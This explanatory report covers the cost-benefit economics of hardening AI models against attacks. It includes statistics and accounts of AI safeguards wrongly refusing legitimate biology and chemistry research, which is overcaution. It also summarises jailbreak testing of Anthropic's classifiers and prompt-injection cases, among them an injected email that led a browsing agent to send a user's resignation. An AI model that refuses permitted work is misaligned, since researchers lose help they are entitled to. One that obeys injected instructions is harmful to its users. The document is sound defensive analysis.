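Cunningham and colleagues replaced the filter on prompts with one that reads the prompt and the reply together, and found that they no longer needed a separate filter for replies. Reading both together made coded answers easier to recognise, but increased the compute used for filtering by half. To reduce it, they added a smaller filter in front, which passes suspicious conversations to the larger one instead of refusing them. If the small filter uses a third as much compute as the large one and passes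 on 10% of the traffic, the two together use on average 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large filter on everything.

The first stage of the final version is a linear probe, which needs even less computation. As a language model writes, it produces lists of numbers that represent the conversation so far. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harm. Because the model has already calculated the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

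The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Cost of filtering, relative to the previous generation | Serious failures found | Serious failures per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
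| One filter for prompt and reply | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the drop in computing overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1% for the final version, compared with 23.7% for the filters of January 2025.

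The 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than the previous generation's rate in the table. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop by comparing it with the earlier 0.38-point increase, which came from a different sample of traffic and a different Claude model. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes everything the filters would have blocked in a month of real traffic, including any genuine attacks, but excludes refusals by Claude itself.

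The gain in robustness is uncertain too. If the final version had failed as often as the previous generation, testers would have found 3.7 serious failures on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. The bounty programme also found none in the previous, two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

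### Who gets refused?

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but the refusals aren't spread evenly across topics. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on them, people working in those fields would have 5% of their requests refused.

Sharma and colleagues found this kind of concentration in their chemical weapons filters. Claude alone refused 3.6% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, and the filters blocked another 3.4%. The filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam, but 26% of those in a much harder one. At equal robustness, larger filters generally made fewer of these errors, so part of the loss probably comes from the filters' limited ability in advanced chemistry.

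*RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, tested 19 leading models in May 2026 on 47 sets of three biology prompts. The prompts in each set share the same framing but differ in risk. Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three of the models failed to refuse prompts that every model should refuse, so a low refusal rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tests AI agents on 61 routine analyses based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Filters that act before the model can reason about the task caused most of the refusals. On such tasks,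 better filters could both reduce false refusals and catch more hazards.

A test needs to score missed refusals and unnecessary refusals separately. BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 398 prompts that a model should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. A model that refused everything would be right on 73% of the prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the scores of 52 models differed by more than 90 percentage points on the prompts they should refuse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same test, cautions that a high refusal rate does not measure the harm of refusing legitimate requests.

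Among the prompts for which BioTIER scores a refusal as correct, 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. SecureBio thinks verified researchers should get answers to these prompts, so refusing those researchers would be a false refusal.

Individual accounts show that safeguards obstruct legitimate research, but not how often, since people whose requests succeed rarely write about it. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* is a scientist's account of running into safeguards while using chatbots to help design a vaccine against Lassa fever. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, reports that ChatGPT blocked ordinary biomedical work and suggested applying for special access, a year after the same user had first complained. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for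 Disease Control and Prevention.

### Where images and language differ

Neither an image classifier nor a language model's filter can separate harmful inputs from identical harmless ones, as with the pharmacist and the poisoner. But adversarial training changes the image classifier itself, so it can cause errors on any input. A filter leaves the language model's parameters unchanged, so the model answers any request the filter allows just as it would without the filter. A 0.05% loss from refused requests therefore isn't comparable with a 5.9-point loss in clean accuracy, even though both are percentages of ordinary inputs. The comparison is closer when developers train the language model itself to refuse, because that changes its parameters and could affect its other answers.

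Users can also notice a false refusal more easily than a misclassified image. Someone who gets a false refusal knows that something has gone wrong and can rephrase the question, try another model or apply for access, but an image classifier gives no warning when it mistakes a cat for a dog.

A defender can also adjust a filter's thresholds without retraining it. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false refusals first, then chose the thresholds that blocked the most jailbreaks within those limits. An operator can even relax the thresholds for some users, such as verified researchers. Changing the balance between accuracy and robustness in an adversarially trained classifier usually means training it again.

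In either field, a defender can sometimes avoid losing accuracy by using more computing. MixedNUTS runs two image classifiers, and Anthropic runs its larger filter on the small share of conversations that the probe flags as suspicious. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied attacks on language models that grade other models' answers. Replacing one small model with a committee of seven different ones reduced the attacks' success rate from 73.8% to 19.3%. The defender then has to run seven models on every input, unless a first stage that uses less computing can pick out the few inputs that need them.

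## When does the accuracy loss outweigh the protection?

Hardening a model causes extra errors on ordinary inputs and helps only on attacks, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what share of the inputs are attacks. Clean accuracy measures performance when none of the inputs are attacks, and robust accuracy measures it when all of them are. Most working systems receive a mix.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, cover the cases in between with what they call the correct classification rate. If ρ (rho) is the share of inputs that are attacks, then

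correct classification rate = (1 − ρ) × clean accuracy + ρ × robust accuracy.

Suppose a standard model has 95% accuracy on clean inputs and 5% on attacked ones, while a hardened model has 87% and 45%. If 10% of inputs are attacks, the standard model is more accurate overall, at 86.0% against 82.8%. If 30% are attacks, the hardened model is more accurate, at 74.4% against 68.0%.

Samsinger and colleagues applied this to published results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Adversarial training had lowered one network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The undefended network classified more inputs correctly as long as fewer than about 17% of them were attacks. In a second set of published results, the undefended network was best when attacks made up less than about 10% of inputs.

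### The break-even share

These comparisons treat every error as equally harmful. But a spam email in the inbox is a nuisance, while a forged payment that gets past a fraud detector may cost far more than mistakenly blocking a legitimate one. Let *k* be the harm of a missed attack divided by the harm of an ordinary error. Let Δa be the clean accuracy that hardening loses and Δr the robust accuracy it gains.

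For each input, hardening adds an average of (1 − ρ)Δa ordinary errors and prevents ρΔr successful attacks. It is worthwhile if *k*ρΔr is greater than (1 − ρ)Δa. The two sides are equal at the break-even share,

ρ* = Δa/(Δa + *k*Δr).

In the example above, Δa is 8 points and Δr is 40. The table shows how the break-even share changes with *k*.

| Harm of a missed attack relative to an ordinary error (*k*) | Break-even share (ρ*) | Attacks needed to justify hardening |
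|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66.7% | 2 in 3 inputs |
| 1 | 16.7% | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1 in 51 |
| 100 | 0.20% | 1 in 501 |
| 1,000 | 0.020% | 1 in 5,001 |

When *k* is 10 or more, misestimating *k* by a factor of ten makes ρ* wrong by nearly the same factor. The error in ρ* is smaller when *k* is low.

The formula leaves out the cost of building and running the models. Samsinger and colleagues include the cost of classifying each input, which can matter because some defences classify every input many times. If a correct answer is worth $1 more than a wrong one and the hardened model costs two cents more per input, the extra cost is equivalent to losing another two points of accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. With *k* = 1, the break-even share rises from 16.7% to 10/48, or 20.8%. Samsinger and colleagues assume that both models cost the same to set up, which favours hardening, because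 adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training.

### A stopping rule for a series of models

A defender who can harden a model in steps can calculate the break-even share of attacks, ρ*, for each step from the accuracy lost and gained since the previous version. The next step is worthwhile if the expected share of attacks is above its ρ*. The next table shows this calculation for the TRADES training method, using its CIFAR-10 results at three weights on stability.

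| Increase in the weight on stability | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | ρ* if *k* = 1 | ρ* if *k* = 10 | ρ* if *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 1 | 4.3 points | 18.2 points | 19% | 2.3% | 0.24% |
| From 1 to 5 | 5.3 points | 6.0 points | 47% | 8.1% | 0.88% |

If 5% of inputs are attacks and *k* is 10, the defender should take the first step but not the second. If *k* is 100, both steps are worthwhile.

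A defender who checks only the next step can stop too early. Suppose three successive versions of a model have clean and robust accuracies of 91% and 34%, 88% and 40%, and 86% and 47%. If 30% of inputs are attacks and *k* is 1, the versions classify 73.9%, 73.6% and 74.3% of inputs correctly. A defender who stops because the second version is worse than the first never reaches the third, which is the best.

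The second set of CIFAR-10 results that Samsinger and colleagues examined covers four versions of a model, each hardened with a different setting. One was the best choice when attacks made up about 10% to 30% of inputs, and another was best above 30%. The other two were never the best choice, even though one of them had a setting between those of the two useful versions. A defender should therefore compare the current model with every version they could realistically build.

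### When the attacker chooses the share

So far, ρ has been a fixed number. In Samsinger and colleagues' game, the attacker controls some maximum share of the inputs and decides whether to attack them. Attackers pay initial costs, such as studying the target and training a copy of it, then a cost for each attack. They gain from each success and may lose something from each failure, for instance because it helps the defender recognise them. The initial costs don't affect the choice, because Samsinger and colleagues assume that the attacker has paid them before deciding. An attack is then worth making if its chance of success is above

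(cost of an attempt + penalty for failure)/(gain from success + penalty for failure).

If an attempt costs $0.50, a success brings $10 and failure has no penalty, this threshold is 5%, the same as the condition V > *c*/*p* gives for an attacker who gives up. If each failure costs the attacker $28, perhaps because the defender closes a valuable account, the threshold rises to 75%.

In the example, attacks succeed 95% of the time against the standard model and 55% of the time against the hardened model. If an attack is worthwhile only when its success rate is above 75%, only the standard model is worth attacking. Suppose the attacker controls half of the inputs. While the defender uses the standard model, half of the inputs are attacks. When the defender switches to the hardened model, the attacks stop. The defender then sees only the hardened model's extra errors and returns to the standard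 model, and the attacks resume.

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes the same incentive in a game where vehicles train a model together. When the attacker poisons none of the participants' data and protection would lower the defender's payoff, the defender goes without it.

The next table gives the equilibria that follow from Samsinger and colleagues' best responses when the two models cost the same to run.

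| Which models are worth attacking? | Attacker controls less than ρ* of inputs | Attacker controls more than ρ* of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Standard model, no attacks | Standard model, no attacks |
| Only the standard model | Standard model, as many attacks as possible | Both sides randomise |
| Both | Standard model, as many attacks as possible | Hardened model, as many attacks as possible |

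Five of the six outcomes are pure equilibria, in which neither side randomises. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) also finds a single pure equilibrium, in a zero-sum game where some errors cost more than others. The defender does best by making the model's probabilities more realistic, then choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one. The paper warns that a more complicated problem might have a mixed equilibrium. According to Dritsoula (2017), most games about detecting intrusions and allocating defences have exactly one equilibrium, which is mixed.

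In the mixed equilibrium of the running example, the defender uses each model on a random half of the inputs, so an attack succeeds 75% of the time and the attacker breaks even. The attacker attacks a third of the inputs it controls, or one-sixth of all inputs. This is ρ* for *k* = 1, the rate at which both models are right 80% of the time, so the defender has no reason to prefer either.

A heavier penalty for failed attacks doesn't reduce the number of attacks in this equilibrium. If it raises the attacker's threshold from 75% to 85%, the defender uses the standard model on 75% of inputs instead of 50%. The attacker still attacks one-sixth of all inputs, and the defender's correct classification rate is still 80%.

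The defender can do better by committing to a strategy in advance. Always using the hardened model deters all attacks and gives 87% accuracy. The defender can raise accuracy to almost 91% by using the hardened model on only slightly more than half of the inputs, chosen at random, and attacking still isn't worthwhile. The heavier penalty now helps, because it lets the defender use the standard model more often without attracting attacks. But as in FlipIt, the defender has to keep defending after the attacks stop.

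In the break-even rule, ρ should therefore be the share of inputs that would be attacked if the defender returned to the standard model. The share attacked now, under the hardened model, may be much lower. If hardening stops every attack, the hardened model keeps its clean accuracy of 87%. The standard model falls below 87% once 8.9% of inputs are attacked, so the break-even share is about half of the original 16.7%.

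Samsinger and colleagues doubt that mixed equilibria matter much in practice, because a small change by either side is enough to make the other stop randomising. They also expect most attackers to attack whenever they can, since attempts take little effort and failures usually go unpunished. The choice of model then depends mainly on the share of inputs the attacker controls. They used 45% for illustration but think the real figure could be as low as 1%, in which case a defender might reasonably use the standard model. They acknowledge that neither side knows this share in practice and that their assumption of equal harm is disputable. In the running example, with a share of 1%, the standard model is better if *k* is 10, but the hardened one is better if *k* is 100.

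### Cheap attacks and hidden models

*On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to any number of models and attacks. It also varies the attacker's knowledge of the model, from complete (white-box) to partial (grey-box) to almost none (black-box). Merkle and colleagues tested three network designs, two training methods and four attacks in several variations, recording accuracy, robustness and each side's computing costs. They used the resulting 300 data points to solve the game for a wide range of costs and rewards.

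Some low-effort attacks turned out to be worth using, although researchers had dismissed them as irrelevant in practice. One kind applies a single alteration to many images. Another designs an alteration in only a few steps on the attacker's own model, then tries it on the defender's.

An attacker might prefer a weaker attack because it can be more profitable. If a success is worth $2, an attack that costs $1 and works 95% of the time earns an average profit of $0.90, while one that costs $0.10 and works 60% of the time earns $1.10. A defender who measures robust accuracy only against the stronger attack may therefore overestimate what hardening will gain. If hardening gains 20 points against the cheaper attack instead of 40, the break-even share for *k* = 1 rises from 16.7% to 28.6%.

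Merkle and colleagues also find that a rational defender would hide as much of its infrastructure as possible. Secrecy can partly replace hardening, because attacks designed without full knowledge of a model succeed less often. But a defender who relies on secrecy loses this protection if someone steals the model or works out how it behaves, and would then need the hardened version quickly.

### The case for leaving models unhardened

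Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should manage the risk of attack without robust models. Their calculation favours hardening by assuming that every attack on the standard model succeeds and that the hardened model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. If all errors are equally harmful, hardening causes more harm than it prevents once the accuracy it loses exceeds the standard model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces 1% attacks, that limit is 0.95 percentage points, so the hardened version must be at least 94.05% accurate. Robust image classifiers typically lose several times more than that limit.

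Training costs weaken the case for hardening. Raff and colleagues report that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and a company that retrains every quarter pays the difference each time. Suppose hardening adds $100,000 to the cost of training and lowers clean accuracy by half a point, and the model makes 10 million predictions before the next retraining. Under the same assumptions, hardening prevents a net 45,000 errors, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $2.22. If accuracy fell by a full point instead, hardening would cause more errors than it prevented and would not be worthwhile at any cost per error.

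Raff and colleagues also argue that many attacks are unlikely or have better remedies. They judge poisoning unrealistic for the average company, partly because it can add a digital signature to each labelled example and detect later tampering. White-box attacks are usually impractical, since someone with that much access could often do the damage more easily in another way. For example, a person who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could probably alter the written record instead. The remaining realistic threat is evasion by attackers with partial or little knowledge. In an experiment they cite, such attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. Hardening can then gain at most 33 points of robust accuracy. If it loses 8 points of clean accuracy, the break-even share for *k* = 1 is at least 19.5%.

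Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to estimate attack frequency and cost for these categories. To test their argument, they examined eight publicly documented cases. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition system, then fraudulently obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have been a better defence than a more robust face recogniser. In another case, researchers evaded a commercial spam filter by building a copy of it, but the email security system had other parts that they didn't attack.

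Robust models were most useful after a security breach had exposed the data and code behind a model, or when attackers could study their own copy of the product. One antivirus program, for instance, contained a list that kept it from flagging harmless software. Attackers could extract text from the list and add it to malware, which the program then classified as safe. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in that case.

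For evasion, they recommend several measures that don't require a robust model:

- **Restrict access.** Require a credit card or a security key before someone can use the model, or add human-written rules that attackers would find hard to get around.
- **Make attacks expire.** Retrain the model regularly, so that an attack designed for the old version is less likely to work on the new one.
- **Audit predictions.** Have people carefully check a random sample of the model's answers, which limits how common successful attacks could be without anyone noticing.

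The audit is the most useful of these for a stopping rule because it can put an upper limit on ρ. If auditors check 1,500 random inputs and find no attacks, the defender can be 95% confident that ρ is below 0.2%, the break-even share for *k* = 100 in the running example. The audit needs only 152 inputs for *k* = 10, but about 15,000 for *k* = 1,000.

However, the auditors must be able to recognise an attack. A model with 95% clean accuracy makes about 75 ordinary errors in 1,500 inputs. If the auditors can't tell which errors came from attacks, they can conclude only that successful attacks make up no more than about 6% of inputs. That would be low enough to reject hardening if *k* is 1, but not if *k* is 10.

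Raff and colleagues make exceptions for three kinds of organisation: those whose systems offer attackers a large reward, such as banks; those that supply models for other companies to build on; and governments and their suppliers. These organisations should list the plausible attacks on each model, harden the models at greatest risk, and change the surrounding processes to make attacks less likely or less harmful. Other companies should still include robustness in their long-term plans, because as they fix easier weaknesses, the model will eventually become the easiest target.

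The major language model developers fall under these exceptions because they supply their models to other companies. We can also learn little about jailbreaks from the eight cases, because Raff and colleagues excluded incidents in which people fooled a system without using an algorithm. Many people jailbreak chatbots just by writing prompts, so the difficulty of designing mathematical attacks is a poor guide to how common jailbreaks are.

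### Rare, severe and unseen attacks

The argument against robust models depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful, which Raff and colleagues recognise is unrealistic. A bank that approves an ordinary loan by mistake may recover some of the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. Suppose a missed attack is *k* times as harmful as an ordinary error. With their 95% accurate model and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a hardened version can lose at most 0.95 points of clean accuracy and still break even if *k* is 1, 8.7 points if *k* is 10, and almost 48 if *k* is 100.

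Underestimating *k* can do more harm than overestimating it. In the earlier example, hardening lowers clean accuracy by 8 points and raises robust accuracy by 40 points. If 1% of a million inputs are attacks, hardening adds 79,200 ordinary errors and prevents 4,000 successful attacks.

| Defender's estimate of *k* | True *k* | Decision | Cost of the mistake, in ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
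| 10 | 100 | Keep the standard model | 320,800 |
| 100 | 10 | Harden | 39,200 |

Here, wrongly keeping the standard model does about eight times as much harm as wrongly hardening it, because the harm from missed attacks grows with *k* while the harm from the extra ordinary errors stays the same.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) recommend a Bayesian approach over games in which each side knows the other's payoffs, because real attackers conceal information. In *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks*, Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues (2026) account for uncertainty about attacks by using ranges for their likelihood and impact to simulate a distribution of possible losses, so a company can see how bad an unlucky outcome would be.

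The defender should use the average *k* in the break-even rule, and this can be much higher than the most likely *k*. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *k* is 10 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000. The average is 109, which gives a break-even share of 0.18% in the running example, compared with 2% for the most likely value. If 0.5% of inputs are attacks, a defender who used the average would harden the model, while one who used the most likely value would keep the standard model. The case for hardening is stronger still if attacks also tend to be more common when they are more harmful.

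The share of inputs that are attacks is just as hard to estimate. A successful evasion looks like an ordinary input, so the attacks a defender notices are disproportionately those that failed. If monitoring catches one attack in 20, an observed share of 0.05% means a true share of 1%. Attacks may also come in bursts. If traffic is steady, a system whose attack share is zero for 11 months and 12% in the last month averages 1% over the year. A defender who can detect the burst and switch quickly to the hardened model might use the standard model for most of the year, but this is dangerous if the first successful attack does most of the harm.

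Filters on language models can be worthwhile at a much lower share of attacks because they reduce clean accuracy very little. If real traffic matched Anthropic's early 2025 tests (refusals up 0.38 percentage points, jailbreak success down from 86% to 4.4%), the break-even share of attacks would be about 0.46% for *k* = 1 and one request in 21,500 for *k* = 100. For someone who considers help with a chemical weapon a million times as harmful as a false refusal, it would be one request in 215 million.

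The formula can also make weak hardening look worthwhile when *k* is very large, because it counts each prevented success as a separate benefit, even if the attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. In the running example, hardening lowers the success rate of a single attempt from 95% to 55%. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from practically 100% to 99.97%. If the first success does all the harm, the hardened model loses 8 points of clean accuracy for almost no protection. At the filters' 4.4% success rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 36%, compared with nearly 100% without the filters. When one success is enough, the defender should calculate Δr from the chance of stopping an attacker's whole campaign and let ρ be the share of users who are attackers. The accuracy loss should then also be measured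 per user, as the harm that false refusals and other errors do to each ordinary user.

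## How do AI developers decide to stop, and what makes them start again?

The break-even rule depends on how many users are attackers and how much harm a successful attack would do. Developers of language models can only guess at both, so they use other rules to decide when a product is safe enough to release. Most of these rules don't include a number. Some developers have had to resume hardening just before a release or soon after one.

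### Microsoft's break-fix cycles

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had attacked more than 100 of the company's generative AI products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) conclude that the work of securing such systems will never be complete. They cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can therefore make jailbreaks harder to find but can't rule them out.

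The goal in "Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" is to deter attackers, ideally by making an attack cost much more than they would gain from it. The paper recommends break-fix cycles, in which a red team attacks the system, the product team repairs it, and both repeat the process until the system is "robust to a wide range of attacks". Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 language models.

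Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give a number for the robustness or attack cost at which developers should stop. One team could stop when 5% of its test attacks still work, and another could continue until only 0.1% do. Both would be following the advice, but if each attempt costs the same, the second system would cost 50 times as much to break.

Any number used to decide when to stop would also have to cover every way into the system. In one of the Microsoft tests, a model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when testers put the instructions on an image. A team that measured only typed attacks could have stopped too early. Repairs can create new weaknesses, so Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continuous attack and defence may work better than a single round of red-teaming.

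### A safety case with a threshold

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer may release the assistant only if the harm it is expected to add each year is below a threshold, T.

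The developer estimates this harm in five steps.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get answers to them. Each answer receives a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).
3. The developer records how long each tester spends evading the safeguards to get a given number of answers. This relationship is the evasion cost curve.
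4. The developer adds the time that attackers would lose to account bans, which a separate team measures.
5. A mathematical model converts the total into expected harm.

The testers should be at least as capable and well resourced as the novices. They can search the internet, buy jailbreaks on black markets and start with the easiest requests. They earn bonuses for succeeding and own no shares in the company, so they have no financial reason to let a weak safeguard pass. If these conditions hold, real novices should need more time than the testers did.

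The model treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice makes Q requests per day and needs *r* answers, and evading the safeguards for all of them takes E(*r*) days. Without safeguards, the work takes *r*/Q days. With them, the novice needs *r*/Q + E(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success. If *a* is the number of attempts per year and D is the harm from one success, then

added harm per year = *a*D × (chance of success with the protected assistant − chance with no assistant),

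where both chances are averages over how long different novices persist.

For example, suppose 20 novices a year each spend 100 days on an attempt, and an unprotected assistant would answer two requests a day from each. If evading the safeguards adds half a day to each request, each novice can complete only 100 requests in that time, instead of the 200 possible without safeguards. The chances of success in the table are invented.

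| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.02 | None |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Protected assistant | 0.3% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

If T corresponds to 0.05 added successes a year, the developer can release the protected assistant but not the unprotected one. If the red team then finds a method that halves the evasion time, a novice can do in 100 days what would take 67 days without safeguards. If that raises the chance of success to 0.5%, the assistant adds 0.08 successes a year, and the developer has to start hardening again.

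The formula needs a correction when safeguards are very strong. A novice's chance of success without the assistant is 0.1%. If 100 days with the protected assistant gave a novice only a 0.02% chance, the formula would count the difference as harm prevented, even though the novice could simply stop using the assistant. The developer should count the added harm as zero in such cases, because these false benefits could hide real harm from other novices.

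### Measured and judged inputs

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team measurements, extended to larger numbers of requests |
| Time lost to bans | Measurements, plus judgement about illegal methods that testers can't use |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Expert estimates based on tests of the model's capabilities |
| Requests a novice makes per day | Expert estimates based on the same tests |
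| Chance of success with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| Number of attempts and how long novices persist | Expert judgement |
| Harm from one success | Expert judgement |
| Threshold T | The developer's choice |

Only the first two inputs come directly from attacks on the safeguards. If the true number of attempts is 200 a year instead of the assumed 20, the protected assistant in the example adds 0.4 successes a year, eight times the threshold. More red-teaming wouldn't reveal this mistake. Clymer and colleagues also don't give T a value, so their rule sets out a procedure without saying how much risk is acceptable.

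They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than having no model. Developers can allow for the uncertainty by choosing cautious values, but the caution compounds. Doubling the estimates of the number of attempts, the harm per success and the added chance of success makes the estimated risk eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious tests could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

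### How quickly must the developer respond?

After release, the red team in the safety case keeps looking for new attacks, including any that appear online. If the estimated risk is heading above T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The rule therefore covers when to start again as well as when to stop.

Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, then tested it in a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to exceed T, because novices need a long time to carry out an attack. The developer therefore has time to notice the jailbreak and, if no repair works, withdraw the assistant. A month would be far too long if an attacker needed only a few answers or a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

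Rapid repair matters even when jailbreaks take hours to find. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes seven hours, as it did for the AI Security Institute's experts in one test. If the jailbreak keeps working, an attacker who needs 200 answers is delayed by only those seven hours. In the safety case, the red team's test version of the assistant is repaired after every three successful requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. If each repair forces the attacker to find another jailbreak of the same difficulty, 200 answers require 67 jailbreaks and 469 hours, or about 59 eight-hour days. Fast repair makes the delay 67 times as long without making the safeguards harder to break. An imperfect repair would reduce this benefit.

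### Prompt injection as a lasting risk

An assistant that reads email or browses the web is also open to prompt injection, because people other than its user can hide instructions in what it reads. For example, a job applicant could hide an instruction to approve the application in their CV.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by telling the database which parts of its input are data. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything it has received. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to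 prevent prompt injection completely, and advises that a language model may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The large developers broadly agree that prompt injection is unlikely to be solved for good. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that no model is completely immune and that its goal was to make attacks harder and more expensive. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the problem as unlikely ever to be fully solved, like scams aimed at people. In April 2026, Gavish wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve the problem and then leave it behind.

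OpenAI hasn't stopped hardening the browsing agent in Atlas, its web browser. It trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model can try an instruction in a simulation, see how the agent reasons and acts, and revise the instruction before using it. In one case, it wrote an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. When this testing uncovered a new class of attacks, OpenAI started a new round of hardening without waiting for a real attack. It trained the agent to resist these attacks and updated it for all Atlas users.

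Anthropic has published success rates for attacks on its browsing agent, Claude for Chrome. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that early safeguards lowered the rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, and that Anthropic wanted to fix more vulnerabilities before making the agent generally available. In a later test, an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, new safeguards lowered the success rate from 7.6% to 1.4%. Anthropic said the improvements informed its decision to move the agent from a research preview to a beta for all Max plan subscribers.

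Anthropic didn't say what attack success rate would have been low enough, and wrote that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk". If each attack independently has a 1.4% chance of succeeding, an agent that encounters 50 of them has about an even chance of following at least one.

The newer Claude Opus 5 did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. But if the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

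### Limiting what a successful attack can do

If hardening can't reduce the chance of a successful attack to zero, a developer can still limit the damage. Suppose an agent encounters 1,000 attacks a year, 1.4% succeed, and each success costs its users $2,000. The expected loss is $28,000 a year. Halving the success rate would save $14,000. Requiring users to approve every payment would save $25,200 if it prevented 90% of the damage, even if the model were just as easy to fool. The saving would be smaller if users approved payments without reading the details.

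Developers now use several limits of this kind. OpenAI advises people to keep its Atlas agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, and the agent asks for confirmation before it sends an email or buys something. Anthropic blocked the pilot version of Claude for Chrome from financial websites and required confirmation for risky actions.

Google's Chrome browser uses a similar approach. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that lets an agent read only websites relevant to its task and act on only some of them. A second model can veto actions that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the proposed action but not the web page, so hidden instructions on the page can't reach it directly. Google began with a simpler version of the website limits because it expected to need experience with real tasks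 to find the right balance.

David C endorses a more general rule that a model processing text from someone should have only the permissions that person would have. An assistant reading a stranger's email, for instance, shouldn't be able to search the user's private files. Ordinary software can enforce this rule even when the model fails to recognise an attack. Developers can also change such rules faster than they can retrain a model, and Gavish reports that Google uses them for immediate threats.

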